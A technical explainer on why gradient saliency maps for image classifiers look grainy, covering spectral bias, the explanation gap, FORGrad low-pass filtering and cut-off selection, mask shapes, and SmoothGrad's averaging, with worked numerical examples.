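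Their Theorem 1 connects function frequency with spatial frequency. According to the theorem, for inputs such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values, if power in the function's spectrum falls off more slowly towards the highest frequencies, it also falls off more slowly in the spatial spectrum of the function's gradient. A network whose output changes abruptly as pixel values change would then have a grainy map.

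The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Replace the trained network with a kernel machine, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ). This compares the image x with each training image xᵢ and adds up the similarities, with weights αᵢ. Earlier theory suggests that the right kernel k for a ReLU network resembles the Laplace kernel e^(−|u|), where u is the difference between the two inputs. This kernel has a sharp point at u = 0.
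2. Keep just one training image and move along a row of pixels. Both pictures vary slowly, so u does too, and where it crosses zero it is approximately a straight line.
3. At the crossing, the slope of the Laplace kernel flips from positive to negative. The gradient therefore jumps from one pixel to the next, and a jump contains a lot of high-frequency power.

Suppose that the training row is a flat 0.5 and the row to be explained brightens steadily from 0.15 to 0.85. The Gaussian kernel e^(−u²), which has a rounded top, gives a very different gradient from the Laplace kernel:

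| Brightness | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace gradient | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.86 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Gaussian gradient | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.47 | −0.62 |

Neither the pictures nor the pixel grid changes abruptly, so the jump in the Laplace row comes entirely from the sharpness of the function. This shows how rapid change in the function can appear as rapid change across a single map, a step that was missing from the shattered gradients argument.

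It is less clear how much this explains about real networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that what the network learns varies as smoothly across space as the images do, which they consider intuitive but unproven. This assumption also rules out sharp edges in the images. They also advise caution about the kernel approximation. Their main experimental evidence is that networks trained with a smoothed version of ReLU have smoother gradient maps.

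Another problem with step 2 is that it applies the kernel to each pixel's difference separately. If the kernel instead depends on the distance between whole images, ‖x − xᵢ‖, the gradient of each term is a multiple of the difference image x − xᵢ. A sharper kernel changes the multiple but not the pattern, and the difference between two photographs is usually about as smooth as the photographs themselves. Such a kernel machine could therefore have a very sharp kernel and still produce smooth maps.

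The theorem also doesn't imply that a grainy map comes from a sharp function. The alternating toy model and the strided convolution with the 2×2 kernel are both linear, yet their maps are grainy. Neither satisfies the assumption that learned features are smooth, and ordinary convolutional networks contain many strided layers. Each explanation may well account for part of the grain.

### The explanation gap

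Mehrpanah and colleagues also propose a measure of how far a method departs from the network. They treat a smoothed map as the exact gradient of some other function f̃, which they call a surrogate. SmoothGrad, for example, gives the gradient of the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data X:

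G(f, f̃) = ∫_X ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

For a low-pass filter, the gap at one image is ‖g − g_σ‖² = ‖g_high‖², the power that the filter removed. This term also appears in the table of errors above. If the perturbation is independent noise with variance s², filtering adds s²‖g_high‖² to the squared prediction error. So the two groups disagree partly because Muzellec and colleagues judge the missing part of the gradient by its effect on their chosen perturbations, while the gap includes all of it.

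For most methods the surrogate is only implicit, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the absolute change in expected frequency compared with the plain gradient:

ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(method)|.

They report these values for a ResNet50 and a ViT-B16 (a standard ViT with 16×16 patches), both trained on ImageNet:

| Method | ΔEF, ResNet50 (×10⁻⁴) | ΔEF, ViT-B16 (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
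| Integrated Gradients | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM has by far the largest gap on both networks. On ResNet50 it lowers the plain gradient's expected frequency by about half, while SmoothGrad lowers it by about 6%. But on the small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad's gap of 0.104 is slightly larger than Grad-CAM's 0.097.

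The plain gradient has no surrogate, so its explanation gap is zero by definition, not as an empirical result, and every other method can only match it or do worse. Using the gap to measure faithfulness assumes that the gradient is the right thing to report. Integrated Gradients corrects the plain gradient's failure to credit an input once the output has levelled off, but this correction registers as a loss of faithfulness under the explanation gap.

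The proxy has its own problems. EF ignores where scores fall in the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage because shifting or rotating a map doesn't affect its EF. But if a gradient map were mirrored from left to right, ΔEF between the two versions would be zero even though the scores were now on the wrong pixels. A small ΔEF shows only that two maps are about equally grainy, and a large one doesn't always mean smoothing. Guided backpropagation has a gap of 0.031 on ResNet50 because its maps are grainier than the plain gradient. Its gap of zero on the ViT probably means that it did nothing there, since it alters the backward pass at ReLUs and this network uses GELU.

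### What a filtered gradient describes

The objection that a smoothed map explains a smoother function needs some care when the smoothing is a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad has one surrogate that works for every image. A filtered gradient generally has no such surrogate, because the filtered gradients at different images don't fit together as the slopes of any single function. At one particular image x, however, it is exactly the gradient at y = x of

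y ↦ f(x + (y − x)_σ).

The filtered map correctly describes how the original network's output responds to smooth changes to the original picture, such as gradual brightening or darkening of whole regions. It omits the response to changes that vary from pixel to pixel.

Whether the lost detail matters depends on what the map is for. The response to smooth changes may be enough to tell whether a classifier relies on the cow or the grass, but finding a tiny alteration that would fool the classifier requires the full gradient, because filtering could remove the pattern that reveals it.

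Even for the cow, filtering can remove too much. The alternating toy model responds to fine stripes, and all eight pixels matter equally. Taking absolute values of the gradient first gives a map of 1s, which is correct, and a low-pass filter doesn't change it. Filtering the signed gradient first gives a map of 0s. A classifier that recognised an animal by its fur could behave similarly, because the region that matters is large and smooth but the evidence within it is fine-grained.

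### Filtering the picture instead of the map

A more direct test of whether a network uses fine detail is to remove that detail from the image and see how the output changes. If accuracy barely changes when the images are low-pass filtered at cut-off σ, the network probably doesn't need anything finer. The opposite test keeps only the high frequencies.

In *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-10 photographs into low-frequency and high-frequency versions and tested a trained ResNet18 on both. For some photographs, the network classified the high-frequency version correctly and the low-frequency version wrongly, even though to a person the low-frequency version looks much like the original and the high-frequency version is barely recognisable. This is evidence against the idea that networks ignore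 fine detail in general.

Filtered pictures differ from the training data, the same problem that Hooker and colleagues found with erased pixels, so a fall in accuracy may overstate how much the network needed the missing detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this by training and testing networks on filtered pictures. On ImageNet, networks reached more than 50% accuracy from high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people, and more than 30% from pictures so blurred that they looked like blobs of colour. Retraining shows that a network can learn to use this information, but one trained on normal pictures might not use it.

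The same work includes something close to the missing control for the perturbation experiment. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, always at the same strength, and recorded how often the network made mistakes. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and training on noisy pictures made it much less sensitive to the high ones. The result may not carry over directly to ResNet50 on ImageNet, because these perturbations are larger than the tiny changes that a gradient describes and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. It would take little compute to repeat the test on ResNet50 by giving ε the same size in each frequency band and comparing the actual change in output with the change that the gradient predicts.

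### Attributing the output to frequency bands

A network can be sensitive to fine patterns without using the fine detail in a given picture. For example, it may react strongly to an added checkerboard even if the picture contains nothing like one. Band-wise attribution accounts for this by dividing the credit for an output among the frequencies present in the picture.

For Gradient×Input this takes only a small extra calculation. Split the picture into frequency bands x_b and the gradient into the same bands g_b. Because different bands cancel out, the total attribution splits exactly:

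⟨x, g⟩ = Σ_b ⟨x_b, g_b⟩.

As an example, treat the jagged row of eight scores from the low-pass filter example (a constant 10, a slow wave of height 4 and an alternation of ±3) as a picture. Here are the contributions for three linear models:

| Model | Output | From the constant | From the slow wave | From the alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all pixels | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| First pixel only | 17 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
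| x₁ − x₂ + … − x₈ | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Removing the alternation from the gradient would lose none of the first model's output, 3 of the second's 17, and all of the third's. The same split works for Integrated Gradients with the difference between the picture and the baseline in place of x, and the band contributions then add up to the full change in score. Some bands may contribute negative amounts, so the values for each picture are worth checking before averaging.

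Photographs usually have much less power at high frequencies than at low ones, so the high-frequency band of the gradient can be large but contribute little to the score. If this were common at the cut-offs FORGrad selects, it would be good evidence for the filter, and better evidence than the perturbation experiment. A large contribution from above the cut-off would be a reason not to use the filter.

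Fourier bands give the scale of the detail but not its position, since each wave covers the whole picture. Wavelets are short waves that cover only part of the picture, so an attribution to wavelets shows both scale and position. *One Wave to Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) computes the gradient of the output with respect to the picture's wavelet coefficients, which give the strength of each wavelet. A user can see, for instance, that a classifier relied on the coarse outline of an animal and on fine texture around its head. The gradient still passes through the strided layers, so these attributions can contain grid effects too.

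*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek et al., 2023) introduced ShearletX, which searches for a small set of shearlet coefficients that is enough to preserve the classifier's output, rather than reading importance directly off a gradient. Shearlets resemble wavelets but also have a direction, which makes them well suited to edges. The explanation is the image rebuilt from the selected coefficients. Earlier methods of this type searched for a mask over pixels and forced it to be smooth, because otherwise it filled up with meaningless specks. Kolek and colleagues point out that a smooth mask can't separate fine detail that matters from irrelevant detail right next to it. ShearletX limits the number of coefficients instead of requiring smoothness, so fine detail can stay in the explanation when the classifier's output depends on it.

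## Applying a low-pass filter and choosing its cut-off

FORGrad (Fourier Reparation of the Gradient) low-pass filters the gradient before a white-box method turns it into a map. It sets the cut-off by trying many values and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient strikes back* (2023), which was later revised as *Saliency Strikes Back*.

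### The procedure

Here is the calculation for one image of width W and height H:

```
FORGrad(network f, class c, image x, method, σ)

    for every point z where the method needs a gradient:
        g ← gradient of f's score for class c at z
        G ← Fourier transform of g, lowest frequency at (W/2, H/2)
        for every wave (i, j) in G:
            if |i − W/2| > σ  or  |j − H/2| > σ:
                G(i, j) ← 0
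        g_σ ← inverse Fourier transform of G

    return the map that the method builds from the filtered gradients
```

Saliency computes the gradient only at the image itself, and its map is |g_σ|. SmoothGrad computes a gradient at each noisy copy of the image, and Integrated Gradients computes one at each step between the baseline and the image. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one per channel, so it is natural to filter each channel separately before Saliency takes the largest.

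The filter adds very little computing time. On ResNet50, it increased the time to compute 100 Saliency maps from 0.78 to 0.89 seconds, or about a millisecond per image. The filtered version of VarGrad was slightly faster than the unfiltered one (40.6 seconds against 41.5), so differences this small are probably variation between runs.

### What σ measures

Muzellec and colleagues give σ in cycles per image and use σ = 224 to mean no filtering. This is confusing because one cycle needs at least two pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide can't hold more than 112 cycles.

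The mask in the pseudocode from *Gradient strikes back* explains most of the confusion. It keeps a wave if its horizontal and vertical frequencies are both at most σ. The waves it keeps form a square in the spectrum with half-width σ, so σ is measured in cycles per image. A cut-off of 112 already lets every wave through, so raising it to 224 changes nothing. If σ were the full width of the square, 224 would be the natural setting for no filtering, but σ = 10 would then keep only waves of up to about 5 cycles per image.

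Software may follow either convention. The *FORGrad* documentation for Xplique, an open-source explanation library, describes σ as a bandwidth between 0 and W, where W keeps every frequency. This fits both conventions, so it doesn't show which one Xplique uses. A quick test for any program is to take a map that is zero everywhere except for one bright pixel and filter it at σ = W/2. If the map doesn't change, σ is the half-width.

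With the half-width formula, these are the effects of different cut-offs on a map of 224×224 pixels:

| σ | Waves kept | Share of all waves | Width of the finest stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 50,176 | 100% | 1 pixel |
| 80 | 25,921 | 52% | 1.4 pixels |
| 15 | 961 | 1.9% | 7.5 pixels |
| 10 | 441 | 0.9% | 11 pixels |
| 5 | 121 | 0.2% | 22 pixels |

(A stripe here is half a cycle. If σ is the full width, the stripes are about twice as wide.)

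The cut-off also determines which of the grids from downsampling a filter removes. The five downsampling steps in ResNet50V2 produce grids that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, or 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 times across the picture. A cut-off of 10 removes the main wave of the first four grids but keeps that of the coarsest. A cut-off of 15, the default in Xplique, keeps the 14-cycle wave as well. Removing all five would take a cut-off of 6, which would also remove any real detail narrower than about 19 pixels, because a low-pass filter can't separate a coarse grid from real content at the same scale.

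The mask's shape also affects which waves it keeps. Because FORGrad's mask is square, it keeps diagonal waves up to 1.4 times as fine as horizontal ones. The *low freq generator* in MMSelfSup, a library for training vision networks without labels, uses a circular mask with a radius of at most half the shorter side. Even the largest circle misses the corners of the spectrum, which hold about a fifth of the waves in a square picture. A σ that works well in one program may therefore have a different effect in another.

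### Hard and soft masks

FORGrad uses a hard mask, which either keeps a wave completely or removes it. This causes ringing, a series of ripples next to any sharp peak or edge. A soft mask avoids most of the ringing by weakening waves gradually as their frequency increases.

A simple soft filter replaces each pixel with half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. This is a convolution with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), and it is circular if the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first. On a row of eight pixels, it passes these shares of each wave:

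| Cycles across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask, σ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel (¼, ½, ¼) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |

Suppose that a map has high scores in one half and none in the other:

| Original | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask, σ = 2 | 6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2 |
| Kernel (¼, ½, ¼) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

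Both filters blur the edges equally, but the hard mask also overshoots. Its highest scores exceed any in the original, and it gives negative scores to two pixels that had none.

The kernel roughly approximates a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve that many image programs use for blurring. According to a reference entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, Gaussian filters do not overshoot at a step. Seequent's *Gaussian Filter*, a manual for geoscience software, also states that their gradual attenuation reduces ringing.

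On a real map, ringing can put scores in the wrong place. If a 224×224 gradient has a single bright pixel, a hard mask with σ = 10 produces troughs about 15 pixels above, below and to either side of it, each about a fifth as deep as the filtered peak is high. Saliency then takes absolute values, which turns the troughs into faint positive scores on pixels that the network may not use.

A Gaussian also weakens the waves worth keeping. In the example above, the kernel passes only half of the two-cycle wave, while the hard mask passes all of it. A compromise is a mask that stays flat up to the cut-off and then falls away like a Gaussian. kikuchipy, a Python library for electron diffraction patterns, implements such a mask as *lowpass_fft_filter*. With a cut-off of 10 and the default width, it keeps all of a wave with up to 10 cycles, 61% at 12.5 cycles, 14% at 15, and nothing above 20.

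To use an ordinary Gaussian blur, one must convert σ to pixels. Wider blurs pass a narrower band of frequencies, as the course notes *Rectangular- and Gaussian Low Pass Filtering* show with averaging filters 0.1 and 0.2 seconds long. In an image 224 pixels wide, a blur with a standard deviation of about 4 pixels halves the amplitude of a wave with 10 cycles across its width. This is only a starting point, because the best cut-off for a hard mask may not be the best for a soft mask.

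### Filtering before or after taking absolute values

The order of the steps matters because taking absolute values isn't a linear operation. Suppose that the gradient along a row of eight pixels is

g = (4, −2, 4, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and the filter is the circular kernel (¼, ½, ¼). At the first pixel, filtering the signed gradient gives ½·4 + ¼·(−2) + ¼·0 = 1.5. Filtering the absolute values instead gives ½·4 + ¼·2 + ¼·0 = 2.5. The full rows are:

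| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then absolute values | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute values, then filter | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can read the first four values of g as a true gradient of 1 plus an error that alternates between +3 and −3. Filtering first cancels the error in the middle of the group and leaves the 1. Taking absolute values first turns each −2 into 2, so the errors no longer cancel and the middle of the group ends up at 3. Filtering first is therefore better if the alternation is noise.

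If the alternation is real, filtering first gives a misleading map. The fourth pixel has a derivative of −2, so changing it changes the output, yet its score is 0. A gradient that only alternates, like that of the toy model x₁ − x₂ + … − x₈, disappears because the kernel gives ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0 at each +1. FORGrad can therefore give low scores to regions where a network responds to fur or another fine texture.

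Filtering before taking absolute values can even change which part of a picture looks more important. For example, the gradient (3, −3, 3, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1) is three times as strong on the left as on the right. Taking absolute values and then filtering gives the left half 11 of the map's total of 16, while filtering first gives it 1.5 of 5. Both results are true of the model, because individual pixels on the left have more influence, but gradually brightening the right half would change the output more than gradually brightening the left.

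Other nonlinear steps cause the same problem as taking absolute values. SquareGrad squares each gradient, which removes its sign, so filtering afterwards can't cancel an error that alternates in sign. A hard mask applied after squaring can also produce negative scores, which SquareGrad should never have. Filtering before squaring avoids both problems.

Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the image, so if the gradient is filtered first, the multiplication puts the image's fine detail back into the map. If the filtered gradient is the same at every pixel, the map is a rescaled copy of the image. Sharp outlines in a Gradient×Input map filtered this way are therefore not evidence that the network uses those outlines.

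### The total of an Integrated Gradients map

The scores in an Integrated Gradients map add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference in class score between the image x and the baseline x′. Whether the filtered scores still add up to this difference depends on where in the computation the filter is applied.

Let d = x − x′ be the difference between the picture and the baseline, and let ḡ be the average gradient along the path between them. The map is a = d ⊙ ḡ. In the Fourier transform of a row, the coefficient with zero cycles is

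A₀ = Σₙ aₙ·e⁰ = Σₙ aₙ,

which is the total of the map. (The same holds in two dimensions.) A low-pass filter doesn't change this coefficient, so filtering the finished map keeps the total exactly. The kernel (¼, ½, ¼) also keeps it, because its weights add up to 1.

Filtering the gradient gives d ⊙ ḡ_σ instead. Its total is

⟨d, ḡ_σ⟩ = S(x) − S(x′) − ⟨d_high, ḡ_high⟩,

where d_high and ḡ_high are the parts above the cut-off. The missing amount is the contribution of the high frequencies, the same quantity that band-wise attribution measures. It is zero if the picture and the baseline differ only in smooth ways, but there is no reason for it to be zero in general.

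For example, if a linear model has the weights g above, the baseline is black, and only the first and third pixels of the picture have the value 1, the score changes by 4 + 4 = 8 from the baseline to the picture.

| Map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Filtered map | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
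| Filtered gradient | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The original method produces a map that sums to the change in the classifier's output and is zero on pixels that are identical in the picture and the baseline, since those pixels can't have caused the change. Filtering the map preserves the total but puts half of it on those pixels. Filtering the gradient instead keeps them at zero, but the resulting map accounts for less than a third of the change.

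F depends only on how the scores rank the pixels, so it can't measure the missing total. The missing total matters more to someone who uses Integrated Gradients to account for the score, for example to report that a region contributed 30% of it. For that purpose, filtering the finished map is safer if the region is much larger than the blur. If the region is small, it is better not to filter.

### Comparing the two places to filter

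Muzellec and colleagues tested both options on ResNet50 with 1,280 images from the ImageNet validation set. These are the values of F (higher is better):

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered map | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
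| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

They conclude that filtering the gradient is best. It never does worse than filtering the map, but its advantage is at most 0.05. The gap is largest for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, where the reported uncertainties are ±0.02 and ±0.03 for each value. Those two differences may well be real, while the ones for guided backpropagation and VarGrad are too small to mean much.

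μFidelity gives no reason to prefer either option. Filtering the map does slightly better for Saliency (0.41 against 0.39), Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, while filtering the gradient does slightly better for guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and SquareGrad. All of these differences are 0.02 or less, with uncertainties of 0.06 or 0.07.

The gap between SmoothGrad's scores of 0.32 and 0.37 is puzzling. SmoothGrad averages gradients, and averaging and filtering are both linear, so they give the same signed map in either order. The gap might come from a step between the average and the filter, such as taking absolute values or the maximum over the three colours, or from different cut-offs in the two versions. Absolute values alone don't explain it very well, because Saliency also takes them and scores 0.28 in both columns.

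The order of filtering and taking absolute values made a large difference in the worked examples, but for Saliency it made no difference to F on average over 1,280 ImageNet photographs. Gradients that consist mainly of fine texture may be rare, or the images where filtering first helps may balance those where it hurts. We can't tell which from the average alone, and the result might be different for a dataset of fabrics or tissue samples.

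The Xplique library applies the filter to finished maps. Its example computes a Saliency explanation and then filters it with σ = 15. This corresponds to the middle column of the table, but without a cut-off search. Filtering finished maps is convenient because it works with any attribution method and needs no access to the gradient. Filtering the gradient itself requires changing the method's code.

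### Searching for the cut-off

Muzellec and colleagues motivate the filter with a model in which the gradient that the software returns is a true gradient plus noise, ĝ = g + ε. They define the ideal cut-off σ* as the lowest one above which the true gradient has no power. Filtering at σ* then leaves g intact, and the only error is the noise below the cut-off:

‖ĝ_σ* − g‖² = ‖ε_σ*‖² ≤ ‖ε‖².

If the noise is independent at each pixel, its average power is the same in every wave. A cut-off of 10 keeps 441 of the 50,176 waves, so it reduces the noise power by a factor of about 114. Muzellec and colleagues calculate that the factor is almost certain to be above 70.

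The algebra is sound, but the model assumes an answer to the question of whether the high frequencies are noise. It also assumes that the true gradient stops at some frequency. If it continues above the cut-off, filtering at σ gives an error of

‖g_high‖² + ‖ε_low‖²,

where g_high is the part of the true gradient above σ and ε_low is the noise below it. Lowering σ increases the first term and decreases the second. If the power of the true gradient falls steadily with frequency and that of the noise doesn't, the best cut-off is where the two are equal.

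In practice, nobody can observe g and ε separately, so nobody can calculate this cut-off. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and use F as a substitute:

```
for each candidate σ:
    for each of 1,280 images x:
        map ← FORGrad(f, c, x, method, σ)
        F(x, σ) ← insertion score − deletion score
    F(σ) ← average of F(x, σ) over the images
σ* ← the candidate with the highest F(σ)
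```

They repeat this for each model and attribution method, then use the same σ* for every image. In its description of the method, *Saliency Strikes Back* takes the 1,280 images from the ImageNet validation set, but its introduction refers to training images. *Gradient strikes back* used 1,000 validation images and printed the formula with the sign reversed, as the maximum of deletion minus insertion. This must be a misprint, because the printed formula would select the worst cut-off. Some gain in F is built in because the search maximises F.

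Suppose that the search covers ten candidate values of σ and that insertion and deletion take 20 steps each. The network then has to run 10 × 1,280 × 40 = 512,000 times. The gradients don't depend on σ, so one set is enough for all ten candidates. By Muzellec and colleagues' count, a single RISE map takes about 8,000 passes through the network, so the search takes about as much compute as 64 RISE maps. It is worthwhile for someone who wants thousands of maps from one model, but not for someone who wants a dozen.

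Muzellec and colleagues show how the Gradient×Input map changes as the cut-off σ falls. At σ = 220 the map is still grainy. At 80 the grain merges into patches, and near 10 the map highlights the main features of the object. At 5 it is too diffuse to be informative. F stays close to its unfiltered value at first, then rises gradually to its maximum, and falls to zero once the filter has removed everything.

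Most of the useful range is therefore at the low end, so evenly spaced candidates like those Muzellec and colleagues used are inefficient. With a spacing of 10, half of the candidates from 10 to 220 would be above 112, where the half-width mask has no effect, and none would fall between 10 and 20. Candidates such as 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 22 and 33 would cover the low end with far fewer runs.

### How the best cut-off varies

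The best cut-off is near 10 in the Gradient×Input example, while Xplique gives around 15 as typical for ImageNet pictures. These values are close enough to suggest a rough range for photographs of single objects, but not a universal constant. In 2023, Muzellec and colleagues thought the best value depended heavily on the dataset, perhaps more than on the model. In their 2024 abstract, they instead emphasise cut-offs tailored to each architecture.

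The choice of cut-off ought to depend on both the dataset and the architecture. The dataset determines how large the relevant objects are. A few cycles across the picture are enough to locate a dog that fills the frame, but a car in an aerial photograph might be ten pixels long, and a cut-off of 10 would spread its score over the road. The architecture determines the frequencies of the grid patterns. A vision transformer with 16×16 patches has a patch grid that repeats 14 times across a 224-pixel picture, so a cut-off of 10 removes the grid's main wave but a cut-off of 15 doesn't.

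Changing the image size affects these two factors differently. Doubling a picture's width from 224 to 448 pixels doesn't change the fraction of it that an object fills, so the object's outline needs the same number of cycles. The grids from downsampling have a fixed spacing in pixels, so they repeat twice as often across the picture. The coarsest grid in ResNet50V2 moves from 7 to 14 cycles, so a cut-off of 10 keeps its main wave at 224 pixels but removes it at 448. The search is therefore worth repeating after a change of resolution, even for the same network and pictures.

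A separate cut-off for each image might work better than one for the whole dataset. Muzellec and colleagues mention this but note that it would take more computation. Separate cut-offs would also make maps harder to compare, since a broad patch in one map and a small one in another could reflect different cut-offs rather than different behaviour by the network.

### Signs of too little or too much filtering

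Someone without the means to run a search can still check a few maps by eye and with some simple calculations. These are signs that σ is too high and the filter is removing too little:

- Isolated specks remain scattered across the background, or a regular grid appears when the map is enlarged.
- Shifting the picture by one pixel, computing the map again and shifting it back gives a noticeably different pattern.
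- F is about the same as for the unfiltered map.

A cut-off that is too low has different symptoms:

- The highlighted patch spills well beyond the object, or separate parts of the object merge. At σ = 10, two bright pixels ten pixels apart become one patch, with its highest point between them on a pixel that had no score originally.
- Faint bands run parallel to a strong patch, or a patch at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The bands are ringing, so a softer mask may remove them without a higher cut-off. The reappearing patch comes from treating the map as a loop, and padding the gradient with zeros before the transform prevents it.
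- A Gradient×Input map looks like a tinted copy of the picture.
- With Integrated Gradients and a filtered gradient, the total is far from the actual change in the score.
- F has fallen below its maximum at a higher cut-off.

Specks are the hardest sign to interpret because, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, the network may really rely on an individual pixel. If a filter blurs such a pixel into its surroundings, F may not show it, since the pixel can still have the highest score and be deleted first. A more direct check is to change only the pixels under the speck slightly and see whether the output changes as the unfiltered gradient predicts. If it does, the speck is part of how the network responds to that picture, and a map meant to show the influence of individual pixels should keep it.

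## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad, which predates FORGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image instead of smoothing one gradient across its pixels. Both methods can make a map look cleaner, but they don't remove the same things.

### The procedure and its cost

Smilkov and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value in each copy, then average the copies' gradients pixel by pixel. (Most papers use σ, but s avoids confusion with a filter's cut-off.) They recommend setting s to 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, s is between about 26 and 51, which makes the copies visibly speckled. They saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

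SmoothGrad takes much longer than Saliency because averaging over 50 copies requires 50 gradients. The same averaging works with other gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, so their work is evidence that the maps look cleaner but not that they are more faithful.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Let f_s(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the network's average output over all possible noisy copies of x. If x changes slightly, every noisy copy changes by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

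∇f_s(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so its map approaches the gradient of f_s as the number of noisy copies grows. Mehrpanah and colleagues use f_s as the surrogate for SmoothGrad's explanation gap. The averaging blurs the function rather than the image, because it mixes the output for one image with the outputs for nearby images.

For example, the slope of a single ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s = 0.1 added to the input, the average slope rises gradually, from 0.16 at an input of −0.1 to 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at 0.1.

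Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the identity holds only for signed gradients. If a pixel's derivative is +3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 3. A map made by averaging absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

The blur is also too local to fix the problem that Saliency gives an input no credit once the output has levelled off. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is nonzero only below x = 1. With a noise level of 0.2, only about one copy in 3.5 million falls there, so SmoothGrad also gives the input almost no credit.

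### Which waves survive the averaging

Take a function of one pixel, f(x) = sin ωx, where ω is the function frequency. Its derivative is ω·cos ωx, so differentiation multiplies the strength of the wave by ω. To find the effect of the noise, expand the cosine:

cos ω(x + ε) = cos ωx · cos ωε − sin ωx · sin ωε.

The second term averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. For Gaussian noise, the average of cos ωε is e^(−s²ω²/2). SmoothGrad therefore multiplies the strength of the original wave by

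ω · e^(−s²ω²/2).

This factor is small for slow waves, largest at ω = 1/s, and almost zero for very fast ones. A filter with this shape is called a band-pass filter.

Now let f(x) = sin x + 0.1·sin 50x, a slow wave with a faint ripple on it. The ripple is a tenth as strong as the slow wave in the output, but the derivative is cos x + 5·cos 50x, where the ripple is five times as strong. Averaging changes the balance again:

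| Noise level s | Slow wave in the gradient | Ripple in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 |

At s = 0.1, averaging over the noise multiplies the slow wave by 0.995 and the ripple by about 4×10⁻⁶, so the averaged gradient is a good guide to the main shape of the function. At s = 2, averaging also removes most of the slow wave.

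Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) give a general form of this account in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They call the gradient's tendency to exaggerate fast variation a spectral bias, and they treat input noise as a low-pass filter that counteracts it. The filter corrects this bias unevenly, and at s = 0.1 a wave with ω = 10 is still about six times as strong in the averaged gradient as in the output.

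*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) repeats the criticism that SmoothGrad suppresses both high and low frequencies. This is true relative to the function's output, but it is differentiation that weakens the low frequencies, so SmoothGrad suppresses only high frequencies relative to the raw gradient.

### Fifty copies leave some of the ripple

The factor of 4×10⁻⁶ applies only to an average over infinitely many copies. At s = 0.1, the noise shifts the ripple by several radians, so each copy contributes an almost random value between −5 and 5, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The average of 50 such values has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the strength of the slow wave. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.05 would take 5,000 copies.

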